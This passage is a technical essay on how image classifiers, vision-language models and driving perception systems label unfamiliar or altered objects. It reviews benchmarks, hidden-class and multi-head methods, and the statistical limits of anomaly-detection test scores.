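### How newer models do

Vo and colleagues saw similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok-4, both newer than the five models in their main test. Tests from 2026 still show large gaps between ordinary and altered pictures.

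In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary rabbit and one with four ears, and tested 16 models on them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures after seeing each for a few seconds, but this score is based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes.

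The models missed removed parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual number about two thirds of the time when the researchers had removed a part, compared with 22% to 36% of the time when the researchers had added one.

The models answered without extended reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on for four openly available models, accuracy rose by about 4 points. Warning all the models that some pictures had been altered also added about 4 points. These results don't show how much reasoning would help GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5.

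Most of these errors seem to come from familiarity rather than poor counting. Poor counting alone would scatter the errors over many wrong numbers, but in *CounterCount* 77% of them were the usual number. The share was still about 74% when the models wrote the number themselves instead of choosing from four options. Poor counting may explain some of the errors, because models also do badly on visual puzzles that have no familiar answer, such as counting tangled loops. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of such puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people averaged 96.1%.

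A closer view of the altered part doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary pictures to 46.7% on altered ones. They made the test deliberately difficult by reminding the model of what is normally true before asking the question. Cropped or enlarged views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several openly available models or made them worse.

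None of these tests includes models released since October 2026, and those may well do better.

### What counts as "unseen"?

Engineers can look up whether a class was on an ordinary classifier's training list. When a model was trained on much of the web, they usually can't search the training data, and a search might not settle whether a class is new to the model. An object could appear only in a few blurry photographs with no useful caption, or in a written description with no photograph.

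CLIP-style models are also less accurate on objects that were rare in their training data, and an unseen object is the extreme case of a rare one. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) estimated how often various concepts appear in that data and found that steady gains in accuracy required exponentially more examples. If each tenfold increase in examples added 10 percentage points, for instance, accuracy on an object with a hundred training pictures would be 40 points lower than on one with a million, even though both appeared in training.

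Miller and colleagues avoided the question by leaving the object's name off the query list, though the object itself was not new to the model. Testers can instead build objects that the model is unlikely to have seen. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), participants put together objects like the half-finished assemblies found in factories, which are hard to describe in words. One open-vocabulary detector, YOLO-World, missed them entirely. Others recognised the general category but struggled to tell the objects apart.

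Altering pictures is cheaper and gives the tester more control. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. But image generators can make the same mistake as the models under test. When Vo and colleagues asked one for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. People have to check every picture, or the test will mark correct answers wrong.

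Vo and colleagues also invented a pattern that could not have been on the web. They drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a simple rule, except in one cell, and asked the models how many marks that cell contained. The models were right 22% of the time, and over half of their wrong answers followed the rule. Evidently the rest of a picture can mislead a model, as its training data can, so a model may give an answer that suits an object's surroundings even when the object is certain to be new.

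A published test also gets less useful as developers train on similar material. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small models to count legs on computer-drawn animals. Their scores on the altered animals from Vo and colleagues rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Gains on the other altered subjects were smaller and less consistent. A higher score on a well-known test may therefore mean that a model was trained on that type of picture.

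### Fewer mistakes, or better hidden ones?

There is good evidence that broad training shrinks the problem. A model that knows the word "sofa" has no need to call a sofa a car, and most things that turn up on roads have names and photographs on the web. Miller and colleagues found that more accurate vision-language classifiers were also better at rejecting objects missing from the query list, as Vaze and colleagues had found for ordinary classifiers. (The pattern did not hold for detectors. ViLD was the most accurate of the seven, and the worst at separating correct detections from errors.)

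Larger models are also more accurate, but mainly on ordinary pictures. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared models that differed only in size, and the larger one was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. Across a wider set of models, the benefit of size nearly vanished on UrbanCars, a collection that pairs cars with misleading backgrounds and objects. Results on altered objects are mixed. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two models gave the familiar answer more often, while Alzahrani and colleagues found that most families of models improved with size.

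The opposing view is that broad training makes mistakes rarer and harder to find, so finding them takes a deliberate search. The five models in the 2025 study would have scored perfectly on an ordinary test, because a model can give the right number of legs for an ordinary dog from memory, without counting them.

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automated much of that search. A person describes the kind of mistake to look for, a language model turns the description into specific scenes and questions, and image generators draw the scenes. Gemini 3.5 Flash then answers the questions. The system discards the cases Gemini gets right, and people check the rest.

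Six recent models averaged between 17.8% and 31.3% on the surviving questions. Those scores are low by design, so they don't measure how often the models fail in general. But the filtering used only one model, and the other five failed on most of the same questions. This suggests that models from different companies share many weaknesses, as ordinary classifiers do.

Some of the scenes had one unexpected thing in a familiar place, such as a toaster where a laboratory would have a microscope. These were the most like a strange object on a road. The models had to answer four yes-or-no questions about the original and altered pictures, and no model got all four right in more than 10% of cases.

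Both views fit the evidence so far, because testers have mostly measured failures on pictures chosen to be difficult. To show that mistakes have become rare, someone would have to test the models on new objects as they turn up in ordinary use. An automated search can produce difficult cases much faster than they turn up on the road, but it covers only the kinds of mistake its designers thought to describe.

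## Can the label be predicted before deployment?

Engineers can find out how a finished classifier labels an unfamiliar object by showing it pictures of the object. For objects they have no pictures of, or have never thought of, they can only study how similar classifiers label things missing from their training, and hope the results carry over to the next unfamiliar object. They can retrain a classifier without one of its known classes and see what labels it gives to members of that class. They can also train several copies of the same classifier, or train classifiers to follow different rules, and see where the labels differ. These methods give useful warnings, but nobody seems to have measured how well they predict the labels of objects that turn up later.

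### Hiding a known class

A hidden-class test treats a familiar kind of object as if it were new:

1. Engineers choose a class and remove every picture of it from the training data, including pictures in which it appears in the background.
2. They retrain the classifier on the classes that remain.
3. They show it pictures of the hidden class and record the label and confidence for each one.
4. They put the class back, hide another one and repeat.

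In *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019) ran this test on eight network designs with CIFAR-10, leaving each of the ten classes out of training in turn. They reasoned that a network with good features should represent an unfamiliar object as a mixture of familiar ones. In their illustration, a network trained without giant pandas classifies one as about 60% bear, because of its body shape, and 39% zebra, because of its colours.

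One of their measures is how much the probabilities vary from picture to picture:

spread = √((|z₁ − G|² + … + |z_n − G|²) / n),

where z₁ to z_n are the lists of class probabilities for the n pictures of a hidden class, and G is their average. The spread is 0 if every picture gets the same probabilities. It is 0.71 if the classifier gives half the pictures one label and half another, with full confidence each time. Six of the eight designs averaged between 0.58 and 0.64, which is too high for pictures that all get the same label. A useful prediction is therefore a list of labels with percentages, not a single label.

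The classifier retrained without the hidden class differs from the one the company will release, which has learned that class. The test measures how a training method treats objects left off the list of classes, and engineers have to judge which hidden classes are a good guide to the objects they worry about. Hiding scooter riders is probably a better guide to how skateboarders will be labeled than to how sofas will be. If the network starts from features learned on another dataset that included scooters, the class was never properly hidden.

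A hidden-class test can also show how many unfamiliar objects would get past a novelty detector. *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) sorted ImageNet's classes into a tree by visual similarity. It trained networks on 266 classes from one side of the first branch and hid 266 from the other side, so the hidden classes did not closely resemble the known ones. With a threshold that accepted 94% of known pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 flagged only 38% of the hidden ones. The other 62% would have reached any later software under a known label. The published results don't list those labels.

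An unfamiliar object does not always get the label of a close relative. *Digital Taxonomist* (2021) reports a test on 330 plant species that the researchers had left out of a classifier's training because they had too few photographs of them. The classifier put these species in the right genus 24% of the time, the right family 42% and the right order 50%, so predicting that an unfamiliar plant would be placed in its own family would have been wrong more often than right. For species it had trained on, the figures were 83%, 87% and 89%.

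Researchers have mostly used hidden classes to build better novelty detectors. Lee and colleagues temporarily removed classes to train a classifier to give labels such as "new cat". In *Novelty Detection in MultiClass Scenarios with Incomplete Set of Class Labels*, Vinokurov and Weinshall (2016) repeatedly set aside about 10% of the known classes and retrained without them. For each picture, they divided the highest class score by the second highest, expecting a smaller ratio for a new object. For each split of the classes, they trained a small classifier to tell known from hidden using these ratios. A picture's novelty score is the number of small classifiers that label it novel. Vinokurov and Weinshall could also have used the retrained networks to see which labels the hidden classes got, but they were only interested in flagging those classes as novel.

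Engineers can also compare features, as Ponde and colleagues did with rangoli pictures. Wide variation in the features suggests that the labels will vary too, but it doesn't show which labels the classifier will assign.

### Weighing labels by the harm they cause

Suppose engineers retrain a driving classifier without the class "scooter rider", then test it on 200 images of scooter riders. They give each wrong label a harm score based on how the planning software would respond to it. "Pedestrian" scores 0 because the car would slow down and leave plenty of room. "Cyclist" scores 1 because the software's estimate of the rider's speed might be slightly wrong. "Fixed object" scores 50 because the software would treat the rider as stationary, as Uber's system did with everything it labelled "other".

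| Label | Images | Harm per image | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 130 | 1 | 130 |
| Pedestrian | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed object | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| All | 200 | 5.65 (mean) | 1,130 |

The rarest label causes 88% of the harm. An engineer who reported only the most common label would be right about 65% of the images and would estimate the harm at 1. The table also shows that halving the number of "fixed object" labels would reduce the mean harm to about 3, while replacing every "cyclist" label with "pedestrian" would only reduce it to 5.

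The harm scores are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If "fixed object" scored 5 instead of 50, the mean harm would be 1.15, and "cyclist" would account for more than half of it.

Finding a rare label also takes many images. If a classifier gives some label to 10% of images, a test with 20 images has a 12% chance of missing that label. 200 frames from a video of one rider are much less informative than pictures of 200 different riders.

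### Retraining with different random seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training pictures. Classifiers trained identically except for the seed can score almost the same on ordinary tests but label unusual pictures differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers that do equally well on new pictures from the training source. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these classifiers, so which one a company releases depends on chance.

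D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies' accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

They also measured how often two copies of ResNet-50 gave the same picture different labels, and did the same for BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. One test set was ObjectNet, which shows objects from ImageNet classes in unusual positions and settings.

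| Pictures | ResNet-50 copies disagree | BiT copies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, only classes also in ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The larger network's copies disagree less, but their disagreement also more than doubles on ObjectNet. Still, two ResNet-50 copies agree on 49% of the ObjectNet pictures, though each is right on only 26%, so they give the same wrong label on at least 23%. With so many labels to choose from, that can't be a coincidence.

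Disagreement between copies also helps explain a mistake. All the copies should make much the same mistake if the training data are misleading, for example because every cyclist in them wears a helmet, but they may give different answers if the data leave the answer open. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that a label is sensible, as when 105 networks labelled a viceroy butterfly "fox squirrel".

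The ObjectNet objects all belong to known classes. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tested 27 copies of ResNet-50 on pictures from outside ImageNet. For each picture, they measured agreement as the share of copies that gave the most common label. Agreement was above chance for photographs of indoor scenes, computer-generated pictures and pure noise, and it was higher when the pictures were more like the training data. Several copies can therefore give some idea of how another copy will label an object, but they are least helpful for objects least like the training data.

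Copies of a network can diverge during training even if they start with identical weights. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports five training runs for each of several networks that learned to judge whether two shapes are the same. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples. For the two networks that generalised best, most runs did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all three.

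Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps in a study of radar images, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 copies of a small network to recognise ten kinds of target, using simulated images with heavy noise added.

| Test images | Least accurate copy | Average | Most accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 87.7% | 94.1% | 97.0% |
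| Real, from a similar angle | 69.9% | 78.9% | 86.5% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 10.5% | 53.9% | 95.6% |

The steep-angle set has only 114 images, from two of the ten classes, so the range might be narrower for other targets. Still, a team that trained one copy and tested it only on simulated images could have released the best or the worst of these copies without knowing which.

A novelty detector would not have helped the team choose among the 50 copies. The share of steep-angle images that the detector accepted as familiar had almost no correlation with a copy's accuracy. Of the four copies the researchers examined closely, the one with the highest share of steep-angle images flagged as unfamiliar, 96%, was also the most accurate, at 81%.

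Rainey and colleagues also tried photographs of small objects and pictures of pure noise, for which none of the ten labels was correct. The detector flagged every one of these images for all four copies. Rainey and colleagues did not report which labels the copies gave the images, since there was no accuracy to measure. They had already trained 50 copies, so they could easily have counted the labels to see whether copies that disagree so much about known targets also disagree about unknown ones.

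### Training classifiers to follow different rules

Retraining with new random seeds doesn't reveal much if every copy learns the same easy rule. For example, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin tube that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. Every copy might do the same, and they would all miss patients who have not had treatment yet.

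Engineers can instead train classifiers to fit the same data by different rules. Suppose the training pictures show only squares and circles. The rule "a shape with no sharp corners is a circle" fits them all, and so does "a shape with straight sides is a square". A square with rounded corners is a circle by the corner rule and a square by the side rule. If one classifier follows each rule, their disagreement shows that the training data leave this shape's label open. (When engineers already suspect a particular feature, Dasgupta and colleagues' small tests are a more direct way to check it.)

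Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, automated the search for different rules. Their method, DivDis, uses labelled training pictures and a second set of unlabelled pictures in which the features no longer always go together. It trains one network with several heads, each of which is a separate final layer that gives its own labels. The training loss is

errors on training pictures + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × label imbalance,

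where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two parts count. The label imbalance part discourages a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label. Mutual information measures how much one head's labels for the unlabelled pictures reveal about another's:

I = Σ P(a, b) ln(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))),

where P(a, b) is the share of pictures that one head labels a and the other labels b.

Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of squares, circles, rounded squares and flower outlines, which have sharp corners but no straight sides. If the first head uses the corner rule, the second head could do several things:

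| What the second head does | Same label as first head | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Also uses the corner rule | 100% of pictures | 0.69 |
| Reverses the first head's labels | 0% | 0.69 |
| Uses the side rule | 50% | 0 |

A simple penalty for agreement would favour the head that reverses every label, even though that head still depends only on corners. DivDis instead penalises mutual information, which is as high for reversed labels as for identical ones, so DivDis favours the side rule.

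In the second stage, the method picks the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of them, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. The person can also look at heat maps that show which part of a picture each head relies on.

In the hardest version of the bird test, every waterbird in the training images had water behind it and every landbird had land. On the worst-scoring combination of bird and background, DivDis with two heads reached 82.4% accuracy. Two networks trained separately and combined reached 34.8%, which is worse than guessing. Using a person's labels to choose the better of two separately trained networks raised this only to 36.0%. Choosing between networks evidently helps little unless they have learned different rules.

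The unlabelled pictures also affect the result. If they were all rounded squares and flower outlines, the corner rule and the side rule would give opposite labels every time. The mutual information would be 0.69, so the loss would push the heads away from the right pair of rules. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method with a different loss. Neither method was always better, and the results depended heavily on how often the misleading feature still matched the correct label in the unlabelled pictures.

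A waterbird on land is a new combination of familiar things, so the bird test reveals little about novel categories. But engineers could use the same heads to study a novel object. If every head labels scooter riders "cyclist", that label is a fairly safe prediction. If the heads split between "cyclist" and "fixed object", both labels are consistent with the training data, and the engineers should find out which one the released classifier tends to give by checking which head it matches on the pictures that the heads label differently.

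### Which rule did people mean?

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who have worked on this problem at the company Aligned AI, call the wider task concept extrapolation. It means extending a concept sensibly to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". A system trained on them could have learned to classify by the faces or by the words. When a smiling face appears with "sad" on it, Armstrong wants the system to produce both rules as candidates instead of applying one without reporting the other.

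Leask, Armstrong and Gorman tested this in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, using a well-known and probably untrue story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. It separated the training pictures perfectly but did badly on unlabelled pictures that lacked this strong correlation between tanks and brightness. Their algorithm then found a second rule that fitted the training data, and the pictures on which the two rules disagreed most. Two of these pictures were enough to show that the old rule was about brightness and the new one about tanks. The paper gives no accuracy figures or technical details, so the demonstration is weaker evidence than the DivDis results.

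Real pictures usually allow far more than two rules. Armstrong gives the example of one handwritten digit above another, with training pictures that show only a 0 above a 0 or a 1 above a 1. People see two possible rules, one for the top digit and one for the bottom. But any piece of either digit would also separate the training pictures, so there are hundreds of rules. Unlabelled pictures narrow them down. A 0 above a 1 distinguishes a rule based on the top digit from one based on the bottom digit, but it doesn't distinguish a rule based on the left half of a digit from one based on the right half. Armstrong considers stopping at two rules a human judgement about which features are important.

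Repairing the classifier still requires a person to say which rule was meant. This matters less for predicting labels, because an engineer can list what each rule would do without deciding which is right. Human judgement still affects the prediction, because people choose the unlabelled pictures and the number of heads. If nobody includes anything like a scooter, the heads may never learn to label scooters differently from one another.

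A novel object may also have no correct label. The people who labelled cyclists and pedestrians never had to decide how to label a scooter rider. The essay *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes someone who has seen only small black dogs, and no other small black things. This person can pick out dogs by the rule "small and black", but elsewhere that rule would include black rocks and leave out white poodles. The essay argues that neural networks typically learn such rules, which separate the training examples without capturing what people mean by "dog". Someone asked to choose between two such rules might reasonably reject both.

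### Why accuracy forecasts don't answer the question

Several methods estimate a classifier's accuracy on unusual pictures before anyone has labelled them. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) based their estimate on how often pairs of networks give the same label, which requires no correct answers. They plotted each pair's agreement on unusual pictures against its agreement on familiar ones, and on many collections the points fell close to a straight line. The accuracies of single networks, plotted the same way, fell close to nearly the same line. Engineers can therefore fit the line using unlabelled pictures, then use it to forecast a network's accuracy on unusual pictures from its accuracy on familiar ones.

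For example, for a network that labels 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, the agreement line for pictures with artificial fog implies an accuracy of about 88%, and the line through the networks' real accuracies gives 87%. Both lines use a transformed scale that stretches the percentages near 0 and 100. On collections where the points fit a line well, the forecasts were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. On images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line closely. In such cases engineers can at least see from the poor fit that they shouldn't trust the forecast.

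*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes other methods based on agreement. One repeatedly trains a group of extra networks and treats the classifier's label for a picture as probably wrong if those networks disagree with it.

Engineers can also look for mistakes by altering a picture slightly and checking whether the label changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tried this with small rotations, blur and other mild changes. On clean pictures, the method was worse at finding mistakes than softmax confidence, and for one group of networks it took 8 to 15 times as much computing. It helped with noisy pictures and adversarial images, where softmax confidence is misleading.

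All these methods assume that each picture's correct label is on the list. Accuracy is the share of pictures given their correct label. If "scooter rider" isn't on the list, accuracy on scooter riders is 0% whatever the classifier does, so no forecast is needed. But pairs of networks could still give the same label to 90% of scooter pictures, and a forecast based on agreement might then be high even though the true accuracy was zero.

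Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. A classifier that labels every scooter rider "pedestrian" has the same accuracy as one that labels them all "fixed object". With the harm scores above, the first classifier's mean harm is 0 and the second's is 50.

### Has anyone scored predictions of the label?

No published study seems to have predicted which known labels a set of novel objects would get, recorded the predictions in advance and then scored them. Zhou and Firestone scored people's guesses at a machine's labels, but only for pictures made to fool the machine.

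Another measure from Kotyan and colleagues is the closest attempt to predict the label for hidden classes. It compares the retrained classifier with a full classifier that had trained on the hidden class. If the full classifier's second choice for cats is usually "dog", a classifier that has never seen cats should mostly call them dogs. For each remaining label, they added up the probabilities each classifier gave it over all the pictures, then averaged the differences between the two classifiers' totals. A low score means the full classifier's other choices were a good guide to how the retrained classifier would label the pictures.

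The scores are hard to interpret. Hiding a CIFAR-10 class leaves nine labels for its 6,000 pictures. If the full classifier were certain of the right answer and gave the other nine labels no probability, the score would be 6,000/9, or 667, whatever the retrained classifier did. Three of the more modern designs scored between 655 and 660. The paper describes the full classifier's probabilities as normalised, but scores this close to 667 suggest that its probabilities for the other nine labels still added up to almost nothing. If so, the scores mostly reflect the full classifier's certainty and are weak evidence of whether its second choices were a good guide.

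A proper test would take fairly little effort. Researchers could train a classifier with one class left out of the training data. Before looking at how it labels objects of that class, they would record predictions from copies trained with different random seeds and from people who had seen only the pictures. They could also include the simple guess that each object gets the label of the training class it most resembles.

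The scoring would need to cover every label, not just the most common one. For the scooter riders, a forecast of 90% "cyclist", 9% "pedestrian" and 1% "fixed object" gets the most common label right but gives a mean harm of 1.4 instead of 5.65.

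## How are driving systems tested on objects they were never taught, and what does a pass prove?

Researchers test driving software on unfamiliar objects by showing it road scenes that contain something odd, such as a pallet or a tiger, and checking whether it flags the object. The best methods now score above 90% on the older benchmarks. But most benchmarks don't measure which label the software gives the object. They also contain a few dozen kinds of object at most, so even a perfect score would prove little about other kinds.

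### From lost cargo to laser scans

Most of these tests use segmentation networks, which label each pixel rather than the whole picture. The networks usually learn from Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes with 19 main classes.

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first public dataset for detecting lost cargo. It contains 112 videos of 37 types of obstacle, including pallets and balls, which are outlined in 2,104 frames. Nine of the 35 objects in the test videos never appeared in the training videos. The paper's own detector used a pair of cameras to classify each patch of the scene as flat like a road or upright like an obstacle, without naming the object. It could find objects 5 cm high from 20 metres away.

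*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) tests networks that classify objects. In its opening example, a network labels a tiger "person" with high confidence. One part of the benchmark reuses pictures from Lost and Found. For the other parts, the team pasted objects into Cityscapes scenes. One set uses 12 kinds of object, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes, and another uses pictures from the web. The team kept most of the test pictures secret, because a detector tuned to those objects could score well without being able to detect any others.

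By 2021 some tests had many pictures but few kinds of object. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) describes one with 810 pictures and only three kinds. Its benchmark has two sets of real photographs. RoadAnomaly21 contains 100 pictures from the web, with 26 kinds of unfamiliar object that can appear anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 contains 327 pictures with 31 kinds of object on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

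Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, extended the idea to lidar. They used a laser scanner and eight cameras to make 70 recordings with unfamiliar objects. Two recordings show things the team came across in normal driving. For the other 68, they put objects such as chairs, ladders and umbrellas on quiet roads while spotters watched for traffic. The paper names about two dozen kinds of object, all chosen because they were absent from the training data.

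### How much have the scores improved?

The main measure is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unfamiliar object, and recall is the share of unfamiliar-object pixels that the detector flags. AP averages the precision over all levels of recall. A detector that flags pixels at random gets an AP equal to the share of unfamiliar-object pixels, which is 0.3% in the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found.

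Researchers also report how many ordinary pixels a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. They call this measure of false alarms FPR95, which is also the name of the miss rate used for image classifiers.

The early camera results below come from Chan and colleagues, and the recent ones from a comparison by Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*. The early lidar results come from Nekrasov and colleagues, and the recent one from Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The simple score is softmax confidence for cameras and the largest logit for lidar.

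| Benchmark | AP, simple score | AP, best early method | AP, best recent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public pictures | 5.6% | 64.9% | 93.6% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0% | 85.5% | 96.6% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7% | 85.1% | 95.3% |
| Spotting the Unexpected, test set | 1.0% | 5.2% | 61.3% |

No single method achieved all the recent results. PixOOD, which has the top score on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, reaches only 68.9% on RoadAnomaly21, where it flags 54% of ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Mu and colleagues' method has the top score on RoadAnomaly21 but gets 77.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a result they attribute to the very small objects in that set.

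A detector can also score well by responding to something other than novelty. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues collected new objects from the web and blended them into the scenes more carefully. The AP of the method that had done best in March fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, although several others improved slightly. Mu and colleagues argue that detectors rely too much on unusual textures and so overlook familiar things in dangerous places, such as a rubbish bin in the middle of a lane. They trained their network on over 6,000 pictures in which they had moved ordinary roadside objects onto the road.

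High scores can also hide false alarms. RoadObstacle21 counts only pixels in the road area, and *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) warns that this kind of scoring hides detections that would cause false alarms in the full picture. Every picture in both of Chan and colleagues' sets contains something unfamiliar, as *AD4AD* (2026) points out, so the sets can't show how often a detector would raise an alarm on an ordinary empty road.

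In lidar scans, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. According to figures in *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026), an average scan in the STU validation recordings has about 99,000 points, of which 45 belong to an unfamiliar object. When Li and colleagues' method catches 95% of the unfamiliar points in these recordings, it flags only 1.4% of the ordinary ones, which is still about 1,400 ordinary points wrongly flagged per scan for 42 unfamiliar ones caught.

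Whole objects are harder to find than single points. On the test set, Li and colleagues' method found 26% of the objects, the same share as the largest logit. An object counts as found only if the detected shape overlaps closely with the real one, so some of the misses were partial detections. On this test, the new method improved on the largest logit only by making fewer false detections. The published scores imply that it made about 38 for every 100 real objects, compared with about 2,300 for the largest logit.

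Later papers don't always report better results. Zhang and colleagues' method, published in November 2026, adds camera images to the lidar data and reaches an AP of 35.7% on the validation recordings. Li and colleagues had reached 74.2% on the same recordings in April, but the newer paper's comparison doesn't include that result.

### Noticed, but as what?

All the benchmarks in the table score only whether software flags an object as an anomaly. Their answer keys distinguish "anomaly" from "not anomaly" and mark some areas to ignore, so which known label the software gives the object doesn't affect the score.

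If the flag fails, the label can still determine what a car does. Nekrasov and colleagues show a chair on the road that a network confidently labelled "other-vehicle". Li and colleagues give an example of a network labelling an armchair "road". The benchmark would treat the two mistakes alike, but a car would probably steer around the chair labelled as a vehicle and might drive straight into the armchair labelled as road.

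Researchers could record these labels with little extra work, because they already have outlines of the unfamiliar objects and would only need to count the labels the network gave the pixels inside them. *DriveOSS* (2026), a new lidar dataset, at least keeps detailed labels for the known classes, so one test can check whether software flags new objects and whether it names familiar ones correctly.

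One benchmark, *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), does score the names software gives to hazards. It contains over 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars and drifting smoke. Software has to detect when the driver starts to react, identify the hazard and name it. A name counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in the software's description.

COOOL tests a different skill from the other benchmarks. It supplies boxes around the candidate objects, so the software being tested doesn't have to find them. It also accepts free-text answers, so a car would still have to match a name such as "kangaroo" to one of the labels its planning software uses.

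### What would a perfect score prove?

Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". A short calculation shows the limits of even a perfect score.

Suppose software fails on a share p of the objects it meets. If the trials are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, it would pass 300 trials only 4.9% of the time. A tester who sees 300 passes and no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. The general formula for this upper bound is

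1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n for large n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. Strictly, the calculation applies only to the software version that did the driving.

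Lack of independence is a much bigger problem for tests on unfamiliar objects. The software's results on pictures of the same chair tend to be alike, so 300 pictures of three objects are not 300 independent trials. In the extreme case, the software handles either every picture of a kind correctly or none, and the number of independent trials is the number of kinds. The table compares the two bounds for software with a perfect score.

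| Test | Kinds | Failure rate could be up to, if pictures are independent | Failure rate could be up to, if each kind always passes or always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pictures of three objects | 3 | 1.0% | 63% |
| The 810-picture test | 3 | 0.4% | 63% |
| RoadAnomaly21, 100 pictures | 26 | 3.0% | 11% |
| RoadObstacle21, 327 pictures | 31 | 0.9% | 9% |

The truth usually lies between the two columns. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

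n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of pictures of each object and ρ is the correlation between results for the same object. With 100 pictures of each of three objects and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 pictures are worth about six independent trials.

Even the figures in the last column are optimistic, because they hold only if testers picked the kinds of object at random from those on real roads. In practice, testers pick kinds they can think of and obtain. The STU team had to be able to clear the road quickly when a car approached, so the staged recordings contain chairs and buckets but no escaped horses or overturned trailers. A perfect score on those recordings would not show whether the software can detect a horse or a trailer.

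### How likely is the next object to be of a new kind?

A company with a log of everything its cars have met can estimate how much it has yet to see. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the kinds that appear in the log exactly once:

chance that the next object is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / objects logged.

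If 40 kinds appear exactly once among the 10,000 objects in a log, the chance that the next object on the road is of a kind not in the log is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. This is because an object removed at random from the log has a 0.4% chance of being the only example of its kind, and the next object is about as likely to be of a kind missing from the log.

A chance of 0.4% means one new kind in every 250 objects, or about four a day if the fleet meets a thousand objects a day. If another 20 kinds appear exactly twice, a rough 95% range for the estimate is 0.2% to 0.6%.

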